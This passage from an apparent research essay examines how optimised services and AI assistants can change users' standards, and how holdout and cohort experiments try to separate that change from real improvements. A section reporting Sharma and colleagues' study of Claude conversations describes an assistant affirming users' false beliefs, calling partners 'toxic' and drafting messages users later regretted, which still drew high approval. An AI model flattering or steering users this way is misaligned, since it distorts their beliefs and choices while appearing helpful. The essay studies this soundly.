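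According to *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions* (2020), even an experimenter who could assign standards at random could not recover this split without further assumptions. Such an experiment would show how people with a given set of standards rate the new version, but the split requires knowing how each user would rate it with the standards they would have had on the old version. Analysts therefore have to assume that certain quantities they never observe together are independent, or define the two parts differently.

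The total also depends on when the test stops. Suppose the change in users' standards adds 1.7 points, building up evenly over 26 weeks, while the worse service subtracts 0.5 from the start. After two weeks the change in standards has added only 0.13 points, so the test shows a fall of 0.37. The two versions score the same in about the eighth week, and by week 26 the new one is 1.2 points ahead. Long-running holdout groups use this difference in timing.

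### Scores that moved while the service stood still

Experimenters can change people's expectations, which are one part of their standards, without changing the service. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six language models. A web page then either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Participants used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

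Before doing three tasks with the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After the tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used and did not vary with the description. How much their impressions changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations, not to how well they had done.

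The experiment supports the idea that satisfaction depends on θ as well as π, but it complicates the claim that low expectations make people content. Participants with low expectations were pleasantly surprised but still had a lower opinion of the model than the other participants. A description can anchor opinions, as the displayed star ratings did in the experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues. Expectations that fall slowly over months of use may have a different effect, which a single session cannot test.

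Standards also change outside the laboratory. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. Visitors can choose the better answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. All the votes studied were on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1 per cent.

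Two other results suggest that the change came from the voters. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes over time, using identifiers based on network addresses, the share of bad votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Harder questions could also have raised the share of bad votes, but controlling for language, subject and difficulty reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points.

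Votes across the whole site show how a change in users' standards can hide a change in the service. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent. For unchanged pairs, the share rose by 17.8 points over the same months. If that estimate applies to all the votes, harsher judging raised the site-wide share by 17.8 points and better models lowered it by about 16.6.

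This is the reverse of induced contentment, because rising standards hid an improvement. Chatbot Arena's visitors could see better models arriving every few months, which probably helped raise their standards, although the data can't separate this effect from other influences that grew over the same period. A subscriber who sees only one feed has less to compare it with.

### Ratings

An average rating can change because the service changes, because users' standards change, or because different users are giving ratings. Suppose 1,000 users rate a service at 6.0 on average, and then 100 of them, who each gave it a 2, leave. The average among the remaining 900 is 6.44 ((6,000 − 200) ÷ 900), although the service is the same and nobody has changed their mind. If 100 new users then replace those who left and each give the service a 7, the average rises to 6.5.

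Attrition can also affect an A/B test if one version drives away more people than the other. Suppose group B began with 1,000 subscribers and lost 100 who would each have rated the new version 2, while nobody left group A. The score of 7.2 is then the average for only the 900 who stayed, and the average for all 1,000 would be 6.68. The rise of 1.2 now consists of −0.5 from the service, 1.18 from the change in standards and 0.52 from departures.

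Companies can also change who answers by asking more people. In October 2019, Steam, a large online shop for computer games, began prompting players for a review after roughly three hours of play, so people who gave up after an hour never saw the prompt. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare reviews written just above and just below that threshold. After Steam introduced the prompt, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold grew by 6.6 points.

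The prompt also made a rating label less responsive to downturns in reviews. Chen and colleagues looked for downturns in reviews written during the first two hours of play. Just above the threshold, a label with fixed percentage boundaries responded to 42 per cent of these downturns before the prompt and only 12 per cent afterwards. Just below the threshold, the figure was above 40 per cent in both periods. The reviews still contained much of the information, but the positive share was now so high that an ordinary downturn rarely pushed it across a boundary.

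People may also start to use the scale differently. If a subscriber who used to give 6 to an acceptable film now gives 7, the average rises even though the subscriber enjoys the film no more than before. Filippas and colleagues found something like this on an online labour market, where feedback scores rose sharply over time without a matching rise in quality. Since Y is the satisfaction that people report, the formula includes this change in the standards change. Some of the 1.7 points in the example could therefore come from more generous scoring, in which case the true amount of induced contentment would be smaller. Researchers treat changed use of the scale as one form of response shift.

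### Retention

Retention is not measured on a rating scale, so users cannot raise it by scoring generously. Six-month retention is the share of users who joined in a given period and are still active six months later. If a service drives away its critics, its ratings may rise while its six-month retention falls.

Month-to-month retention is less reliable because it rises as the people most likely to leave drop out. Suppose half of 1,000 new subscribers have a 50 per cent chance of leaving each month, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. On average, 70 per cent stay through the first month, 76 per cent of those remaining stay through the second, and 81 per cent of those remaining after that stay through the third, although no subscriber's chance of leaving has changed.

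A simple model shows what else can raise retention. Suppose a person stays when

Y(π, θ) + h ≥ V(θ)

where h stands for habit and the trouble of leaving, and V(θ) is the satisfaction the person expects from the best alternative. Retention can rise because the service improves, because standards change, because the habit strengthens or because the alternatives look worse. If someone scores the service at 5.5 and the best alternative at 6.0, they leave when h is zero. When h is 1, they stay with a service they like less. A change in standards can also work through V. A subscriber who has lost patience with long documentaries no longer sees much reason to join a rival service that specialises in them.

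Users of AI assistants sometimes show both habit without liking and a low opinion of the alternatives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes a group of heavily dependent users who kept returning compulsively after saying they meant to act on their own. Some worried about reaching their message limit, and some dismissed therapy or family as inadequate. Each of them would count as a success in a retention figure. However, the study analysed single conversations, so it could not show whether the assistant had caused the dependence or how long the dependence lasted.

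### Well-being surveys

A well-being survey covers a person's whole life, so it can detect effects that ratings miss, such as lost sleep or time away from friends. This breadth also makes it less sensitive to changes in satisfaction with the service. Suppose a video service contributes 5 per cent of a person's life satisfaction, so that a rise of 1.2 points in satisfaction with the service adds 0.06 points on the survey's ten-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test would need about 17,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

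People's standards also affect their survey answers. When conditions improve, people's point of reference rises and their reports drift back towards the old level, a process psychologists call the "hedonic treadmill". Chen and colleagues discuss this idea and cite Easterlin's 1974 finding that rising national income had not brought lasting increases in reported happiness. A survey would therefore understate lasting gains. It would also understate lasting losses if people adapted to worse conditions, as in the cases of deprivation that Sen and Nussbaum describe.

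A flat result is therefore hard to interpret. Two randomised trials that Sharma and colleagues cite, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, followed people through sustained use of AI systems and found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper says that people readily follow the advice. The simplest explanation is that the advice makes little difference to people's lives. Real changes and changes in standards could also have offset each other, but a flat survey score is no evidence that they did.

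Survey scores depend on who responds as much as ratings do. If a service emails its well-being survey only to current users, the survey misses people who left because the service was making them miserable.

### Approval of conversations that could mislead users

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how approval relates to the risk of harm. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion, call the user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

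The researchers used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Problems were more frequent in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

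The approval findings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline for all rated conversations, and this held for beliefs, value judgments and actions. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns in every subject area, so more generous ratings in personal conversations than in technical ones do not fully explain the result.

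Approval was well below the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had already acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own. Some users had sent messages drafted by the assistant and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The low approval is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

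Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval, even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. These cases come closest to induced contentment, because beliefs are part of θ and the users seemed satisfied with the outcome. But the assistant often endorsed beliefs that users had brought to the conversation. Someone who arrives convinced of a conspiracy may both prompt the assistant to agree and enjoy the agreement, which is flattery rather than a change in the user's standards.

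The data cannot separate these explanations. Users chose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to rate one that stands out as helpful or problematic. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Most of the classifications identify potential for harm without confirming that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues also did not measure users' standards before and after they used the assistant. Their results are good evidence that high approval does not rule out this kind of risk, but much weaker evidence that the assistant changed what users want.

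Sharma and colleagues tested whether training on feedback would make the problem worse, as the raw approval figures might suggest. They used a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer and that developers use to score answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change how often the selected answer was disempowering. Developers had trained this model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it did not reproduce the bias in the thumbs data.

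### What the absence of complaints can show

An operator may point out that harmed users would complain, and that few do. How much this proves depends on how often harmed and unharmed users stay silent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular user has been harmed, and then receives no complaint from them. If a harmed user stays silent with probability s₁ and an unharmed user with probability s₂, Bayes' rule gives

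P(harm | silence) = 0.2 s₁ ÷ (0.2 s₁ + 0.8 s₂)

With invented rates of silence, the results are:

| Harmed users who stay silent | Unharmed users who stay silent | Chance of harm after silence | Chance of harm after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 2.5% | 88% |
| 95% | 97% | 19.7% | 29% |

Silence is strong evidence that a user is fine if nine in ten harmed users complain, but very weak evidence if only one in twenty does, because harmed and unharmed users then behave nearly alike. A complaint is also weaker evidence of harm in the second case, since most complaints come from users with other grievances.

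The top row suits failures that users notice, such as a film that stops halfway through. On Steam, players complained about failures that developers acknowledged in their own announcements, and these complaints still showed up in the scores after the review prompt. According to Chen and colleagues, such failures lowered the overall score by 2.9 points after the prompt, compared with 1.0 point before it.

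Induced contentment belongs in the bottom row. The economist Albert Hirschman described how customers respond to decline by leaving, complaining or staying loyal. A user whose standards have fallen along with the service may see no decline to respond to. Sharma and colleagues note that even people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018 per cent, and they think both figures are probably lower bounds.

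More users would strengthen the evidence from complaints only if the operator knew how often unharmed users complain. In the bottom row, a service with a million users would receive about 34,000 complaints if 20 per cent of users had been harmed, and about 30,000 if none had. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, but the operator would also receive 34,000 complaints if nobody had been harmed and 3.4 per cent of users complained instead of 3 per cent.

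### Measured success and real success

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical reply, restates his argument that easily measured goals are easier to optimise than others, and that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions. Programs may therefore keep optimising a measure well after it stops tracking what people want. The reply questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, but does not present its objections as decisive.

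The gap can keep growing only if people overlook it or cannot close it. Sharma and colleagues interpret Christiano's scenario as one in which people can no longer perceive the world accurately or evaluate it by their own values. Induced contentment can cause this on a small scale, because the optimised service changes the people whose judgment would reveal the problem. The votes on Chatbot Arena are evidence that this is not inevitable, because people who kept encountering better products became harder to please.

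Users' standards affect satisfaction ratings, retention and well-being surveys, so a single change in standards can raise all three. A manager who distrusts the ratings might check them against the other two, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A language test for subscribers who used to take the video service's lessons would depend much less on their standards, though it would cover only one of the things they used to want.

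## Holdout groups and what they can separate

A holdout group stays on the old version of a service after other users have moved to the new one. Comparing the two groups over months shows the new version's total effect, including effects too slow for an ordinary test to detect. To find out how much of that effect comes from changes in the users themselves, experimenters have to compare people who have used the new version for a long time with people who started recently, while both groups are using it. Google and Microsoft have measured such changes this way or by related methods, but mainly through clicks and page views, which don't show what users want or expect. In experiments on social media feeds, switching a ranking algorithm off changed people's political attitudes very little, but one experiment found that switching it on shifted them.

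### The plain holdout

The video service might choose 1 per cent of its subscribers at random and keep them on the January program while everyone else gets each update. In December, the operator compares the two groups' ratings. With the invented scores from the previous section, the difference is 7.2 − 6.0 = 1.2 points. Like an A/B test, this comparison gives only the total difference and doesn't divide it into parts.

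A long holdout captures the joint effect of many launches. Suppose the operator launches 40 changes in a year, and each gained 0.01 stars in its own two-week test. These gains add up to 0.4 stars. If the gap between the holdout and other users is only 0.25 stars, novelty may have worn off, or luck may have inflated some of the test results. If the gap is 0.6, users may have kept changing after the tests ended, or the launches may work better together than separately.

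The holdout also provides a stand-in for θ\*, the standards users would otherwise hold, because holdout members' standards drift as everyone's would have anyway. Here θ\* means users' standards after a year on a fixed version of the service, not after a year without it.

A holdout group requires the operator to maintain the old version, and users in the group miss any real improvements. For an AI assistant, the operator would have to run an old model alongside its successors for months.

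### Three cohorts on two services

To isolate the change in users, the operator can divide them at random into three cohorts. A control cohort stays on the old version throughout, a long-exposed cohort has the new version throughout, and a newly switched cohort moves from the old version to the new one in the last period. In a 26-week test of the video service, the results might be:

| Cohort | Weeks 1 to 24 | Weeks 25 and 26 | Average rating at the end |
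|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Old version | Old version | C₁ = 6.0 |
| Long-exposed | New version | New version | T₂ = 7.2 |
| Newly switched | Old version | New version | T₃ = 5.5 |

User learning is the difference between the two cohorts that end on the new version:

δ = T₂ − T₃ = 7.2 − 5.5 = 1.7

People in the newly switched cohort rate the new version by the old standards, a score the ordinary test doesn't include. The rest of the total, T₃ − C₁ = −0.5, is the change in the service.

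*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper, attributes the experimental approach to earlier work at Google and justifies it with a simple model. In the last period, a user on the old version has an expected score of α + β, where α is a baseline and β is the effect of anything that affects everyone in that period, such as a holiday. The new version adds an immediate effect τ and a learned effect δ, which starts at zero and develops with exposure. The expected score is therefore α + β + τ + δ for the long-exposed cohort and α + β + τ for the newly switched cohort, so subtracting the second from the first leaves δ.

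The subtraction works only if the newly switched cohort has not yet started to change. If the 1.7 points build up evenly over 26 weeks, two weeks on the new version add 0.13 points to that cohort's rating, and the measured difference is 1.57 instead of 1.7. A shorter last period would reduce this error but give people less time to form an opinion.

The model also assumes that the service has its full direct effect at once. If the new version teaches languages better, subscribers may need months to notice, and the test would count this improvement as user learning. Personalisation causes a similar problem, because after 26 weeks the new program has far more data on how subscribers with long exposure respond to it, and may choose better videos for them even by their old standards. The cohorts would then receive different quality of service from the same program. The operator could reduce this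 difference by having the program choose videos for both cohorts in the last two weeks without using anything it recorded during the test.

With more cohorts, the operator can also follow the change as it develops. One cohort switches to the new version in each period, and the operator compares it with the cohort that has had the new version from the start. This design, which Sadeghi and colleagues describe as a ladder, shows whether users are still changing, but dividing the same number of users among more cohorts makes each comparison less precise.

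### Returning users to the old version

In a reverse test, the operator returns long-exposed subscribers to the old version and compares their ratings with the control cohort's. Both groups now use π₀, so the difference is Y(π₀, θ₁) − Y(π₀, θ₀). The control cohort rates the old version 6.0, and the returning subscribers might give it any of these scores:

- 7.7, which is higher by the full 1.7 points. They have become easier to please in general, as they would if their expectations had fallen, or they have started to score more generously.
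- 6.2, which is nearly the same as the control cohort's. Most of the extra satisfaction depended on the new version, which suggests a taste for what it offers or skill in using it.
- 5.0, which is lower. They may now want things the old version does not provide, or they may simply be annoyed at losing a version they were used to.

A high rating could also reflect relief. People who spent six months on a worse version may enjoy the old version more than those who never left it, until they get used to it again. The operator should keep them on the old version for some months and repeat the survey, which would be the experiment that Elster's test suggests. If subscribers start watching long documentaries again by the spring, resignation becomes a more likely explanation than learning.

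### What user learning includes

User learning combines several changes, and only some of them could be induced contentment. The reverse test helps to separate them:

| What changes with exposure | Effect on δ | Returning users' rating of the old version, compared with the control cohort's |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in using the new version | Raises it | Similar, or lower if old skills have faded |
| Novelty wearing off | Lowers it | Briefly higher if the old version now feels fresh |
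| A taste for what the new version offers | Raises it | Similar or lower |
| Lower expectations | Raises it | Higher |
| More generous scoring | Raises it | Higher |

These changes can also mask one another. If novelty adds 0.4 points to the newly switched cohort's rating, T₃ becomes 5.9. The test then gives a δ of 1.3 and a change in service of −0.1, so the new version looks almost as good as the old one by the old standards. If an unfamiliar menu instead lowers the newly switched cohort's rating by 0.3 points, δ becomes 2.0 and the new version looks worse than it is.

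The reverse test cannot separate lower expectations from generous scoring, because both raise the rating of almost anything. It also cannot show whether users would have approved of a taste they acquired. For example, a subscriber who has come to love silent film and one who has lost patience with anything over two minutes may both rate the new version higher and the old one lower.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

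Google's search advertising group used these ideas to study whether people learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they couldn't measure this just by running an A/B test for longer and watching the gap between the groups. The direct effect of a change varied with the season and with other system updates, and even small variations could overshadow the slow change in users. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model.

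The first solution was to show both groups identical ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. This is called a reverse test if both groups get the old ads. The method gives no results until the experiment is over, which can take several months.

Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a comparison they could make every day. They identified users by cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day, they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample from a large pool of browsers that otherwise received the old ads, and compared that sample with browsers that had been receiving the new ads for weeks. The daily difference is T₂ − T₃ with a newly switched group that has almost no time to change.

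The group followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if half of the remaining change happens every four weeks, seven-eighths of the total change has happened after 12 weeks. The studies typically lasted about three months.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls the two directions of change "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". Which one occurred depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to quality, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the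 business.

They also considered whether the measured changes might be an artefact, since browsers that keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. They think this is unlikely because ad quality predicted the changes, and there is no obvious reason for it to predict cookie-tracking errors. They ran comparisons where no effect should appear, and checked that the size of the change varied with the size of the treatment.

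The results are strong evidence that people's behaviour changes with exposure and that experiments can measure the change. They don't show that people became more satisfied with poor ads. Users responded to poor ads by clicking less, which gave the company a reason to improve them. Clicks also leave users' standards unclear, because the click rate would fall whether users resented the ads or had become so used to them that they no longer noticed them. Users who resented the ads would be less satisfied with the search page, while those who no longer noticed them might be more satisfied.

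### Estimating user learning from an ordinary test

The three-cohort design requires planning and many users, so Sadeghi and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the two groups of an ordinary A/B test. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's average has changed:

δ = (T at the end − T at the start) − (C at the end − C at the start)

Suppose the video service's new version scores 5.4 in the first week and 7.2 in the last, while the old version scores 5.9 and then 6.0. The estimate is (7.2 − 5.4) − (6.0 − 5.9) = 1.7. Subtracting the old version's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

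The two-group method is usually more precise than the ladder design. In Sadeghi and colleagues' analysis, the variance of its estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where n is the total number of users, σ² is the variance of individual scores and ρ is the correlation between a user's scores in the two periods. For a ladder design with k equal cohorts, the variance is 2kσ²/n. With a correlation of 0.5, the two-group estimate has a third less variance than a ladder with three cohorts, and the difference is much larger with 14 cohorts. In a simulated 14-day experiment, the two-group method estimated the learning effect with a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.105 for the ladder design.

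The greater precision depends on assuming that the new version's direct effect stays the same over time. If subscribers particularly like short clips in December, the method will count that seasonal effect as user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues say large errors of this kind are rare in practice. An optimised service has a more serious problem because its program keeps changing. If the program gets better at finding good films between January and December, the treatment group's ratings will rise even if users haven't changed. The three-cohort design avoids this error by comparing long-exposed and newly switched users at the same time, but the problem of personalisation remains.

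Sadeghi and colleagues use an experiment on the msn.com home page to show why the trend matters. The treatment replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Total clicks on the page rose by 4.7 per cent, clicks on the button by 28 per cent, and clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent. A manager looking only at these totals might have launched the change.

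The extra clicks on the new button fell quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that confused users kept pressing the button because they expected the old website, and that some may have tried the next button to see whether it still worked. The team stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users. Sadeghi and colleagues applied their method to total clicks and found a statistically significant fall in the effect over time (p = 0.0083). However, nobody measured confusion directly, and the same decline could occur if people had enjoyed trying a new button and then lost interest.

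A second Microsoft experiment shows how quickly novelty effects can fade. After an update, about 300,000 users of an application saw a special page describing the changes, while a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. The special page reduced views of the regular page by 5.07 per cent over the first three days and 3.11 per cent in the first week. By the third week, the difference was 1.23 per cent and could have been due to chance. Standards that develop over months would follow a different curve, so a ladder of cohorts could help separate them from novelty.

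### Twitter's unranked group

The best-documented plain holdout on a social network began in 2016, when Twitter (now X) introduced a personalised ranking of posts and excluded a random 1 per cent of its users worldwide. These users continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to study the reach of political posts. It compared the group with a sample of 4 per cent of other users, who had the ranked feed unless they opted out.

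The study's amplification ratio is zero if a post is equally likely to reach a user in either group, and 100 per cent if users in the ranked group are twice as likely to see it. In Canada, the ratio was 43 per cent for posts by Liberal politicians and 167 per cent for posts by Conservatives. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left.

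These results concern what people saw. Huszár and colleagues did not measure whether years of ranking had changed what users wanted from a feed or how they judged it. Twitter could have investigated this by giving some of the excluded users the ranked feed and surveying them alongside people who had used it since 2016.

The experiment also shows how other users can contaminate a holdout. People in the unranked group saw posts that people in the ranked group had shared, so ranking affected them indirectly. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the groups more alike and the estimates of ranking's effect too small. If the video service's holdout picked up 30 per cent of the change in standards from friends who used the new version, a true change of 1.7 points would be measured as 1.19.

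Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment. An operator that uses a satisfaction holdout this way may encourage the change the holdout was meant to detect. If it chooses updates because they widen the gap between ranked and unranked users after a year, it favors anything that raises satisfaction within that year, including changes in the users. To avoid this, the operator would have to keep the holdout results out of its launch decisions, or at least treat user learning as a warning instead of a gain.

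### Switching a feed algorithm off

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test the effect of removing its ranking algorithms during the 2020 US election campaign. They randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed.

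People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Over the three-month study, the new feed did not significantly change political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This is close to a reverse test, since most participants had used an algorithmic feed before the study, but the comparison group is different. A reverse test compares returning users with people who never left the old version, whereas Guess and colleagues compared people taken off the algorithm with people who stayed on it. The study would find no difference if the algorithm had already changed both groups' attitudes and the change lasted, or if the algorithm had never affected those attitudes.

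The fall in use is equally hard to interpret, because participants may have found the chronological feed worse by the standards they had always held, or the algorithm may have given them a taste for what it supplied. Many could satisfy that taste elsewhere. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people moved to the chronological feed spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, both of which have recommendation algorithms. Their friends also still had ranked feeds, which affected what those friends saw and shared.

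### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching people onto X's algorithmic feed and switching them off it. Researchers independent of the company recruited active US users in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Of those recruited, 76 per cent were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

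Gauthier and colleagues estimate the effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers in the second row mean more conservative attitudes:

| Outcome | Switched from chronological to algorithmic | Switched from algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
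| Party allegiance and hostility to the other side | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Switching the algorithm on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and raised unfavourable views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Switching it off did not produce the opposite effects. A full reversal of the 0.12 shift in attitudes would have given an estimate of about −0.12. The reported estimate was +0.02, with an implied standard error of about 0.02, so a reversal that large is very unlikely in the group that switched the algorithm off.

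The two columns describe different people, however. Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same group. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older on average and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to its content. A direct test for reversal would have returned some of the newly switched users to the chronological feed and compared them with users who had stayed on that feed throughout.

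The accounts people followed may explain this. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If they later turned the algorithm off, they would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

This complicates any reverse test on a service that users can customise. Returning people to the old program does not restore the old service if their subscriptions, playlists or contacts have changed. A lasting difference may come from those changes as well as from a change in their standards. The video service's operator could give returning subscribers the control cohort's mix of videos for a few weeks, so that both groups judge the same mix.

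Gauthier and colleagues provide better evidence that a feed can change people than the YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues, which found almost no effect on opinions. Exposure lasted weeks instead of minutes, although the platform and many of the questions also differed. Policy priorities and beliefs about current events are part of θ, so the experiment supports the first two conditions for induced contentment, that users' standards changed and that the system caused the change. It does not establish the third, because it cannot show whether the change in attitudes contributed to the rise in engagement. Engagement may have risen only because the algorithm chose posts that people found more engaging. The survey also did not ask whether people expected less of their feed.

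### Departures from the cohorts

In the X experiment, 22.7 per cent of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who did not. Gauthier and colleagues calculated bounds on the result under the most and least favourable assumptions about who left, and concluded that selective departures did not explain their findings.

Departures can especially distort the three-cohort design because the cohorts spend such different lengths of time on the new version. In the previous section's example, departures raised the new version's average rating by 0.52 points. Nobody in the newly switched cohort has had time to leave for the same reason, so departures would account for 0.52 of the 1.7 points attributed to user learning. The operator can avoid this error by surveying everyone it originally assigned, including people who have cancelled, if enough of them answer.

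In tests that identify people by cookies, users can also change cohorts without knowing it. Someone who deletes their cookies looks like a new user, and the system may assign them to a different version, which makes the cohorts more alike. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend limiting the analysis to users who were present at the start, but if staying is related to satisfaction, the remaining group can be easier to please than the original one.

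### How many people to ask

Holdout experiments can detect changes in standards only if they measure them. Clicks are cheap to collect from millions of people, while surveys need far fewer people but depend on their willingness to answer. The number of answers each group needs is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. For a test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations therefore requires about 1,570 answers per group, or 4,710 for three cohorts. If only 5 per cent of users answer, the operator has to invite about 31,400 people in each cohort.

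The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the invented δ of 1.7 points is 0.85 standard deviations, and 22 answers per group would be enough to detect it. Detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, as in the X experiment, takes about 1,090 per group. A strong effect on only 2 per cent of users might shift the average by 0.02 standard deviations, which takes about 39,000 per group to detect.

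Surveying people before the experiment as well can reduce the sample size needed. If earlier answers have a correlation of 0.6 with later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the sample size by 36 per cent, from 1,570 to about 1,000 per group. The earlier answers also show whether people who later leave were less satisfied from the start.

Adding more people does not help if both versions of the service change users in the same way. Suppose the January program and its successor each reduce subscribers' patience with long films by the same amount. The newly switched cohort has lost as much patience as the long-exposed one, so δ is zero. Returning users to the January program would not reveal the change either. Detecting it requires a comparison with people who have not been using the service.

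## Comparison with people who do not use the system

Researchers can detect changes that every version of a service produces by comparing users with people who never joined, people who get access later, or users who are paid to stop for a while. Each method needs its own assumption about what users would have been like without the service. Studies of this kind found that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook, that student mental health worsened slightly where Facebook arrived, and that many users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer these platforms not to exist. These studies detect people who use a service without being content with it. But if a harmful service has made its users content, comparing their happiness with other people's can make it look beneficial. A stronger test is to have people who have not been exposed to the service judge how its users spend their time.

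### People who never joined

Comparing subscribers with people who never subscribed is inexpensive, but it assumes that the two groups would have been alike without the service, at least after analysts adjust for age, income and other recorded characteristics. Suppose people who join the video service would have rated their lives 6.4 out of ten without it, while those who never join rate theirs 6.9. If the service adds 0.2 points, subscribers report 6.6 and seem 0.3 points worse off than non-subscribers, even though the service has helped them.

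Adjusting for known characteristics may not solve the problem. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used data from two large experiments to compare standard non-experimental methods with the experimental results. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. Most earlier research on social media and mood relied on such methods.

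Comparing the standards of users and non-users has the same weakness. Someone who loves long documentaries may avoid a service known for two-minute clips. That person has more patience with long films than the average subscriber, but the difference existed before either of them could join.

### People who get access later

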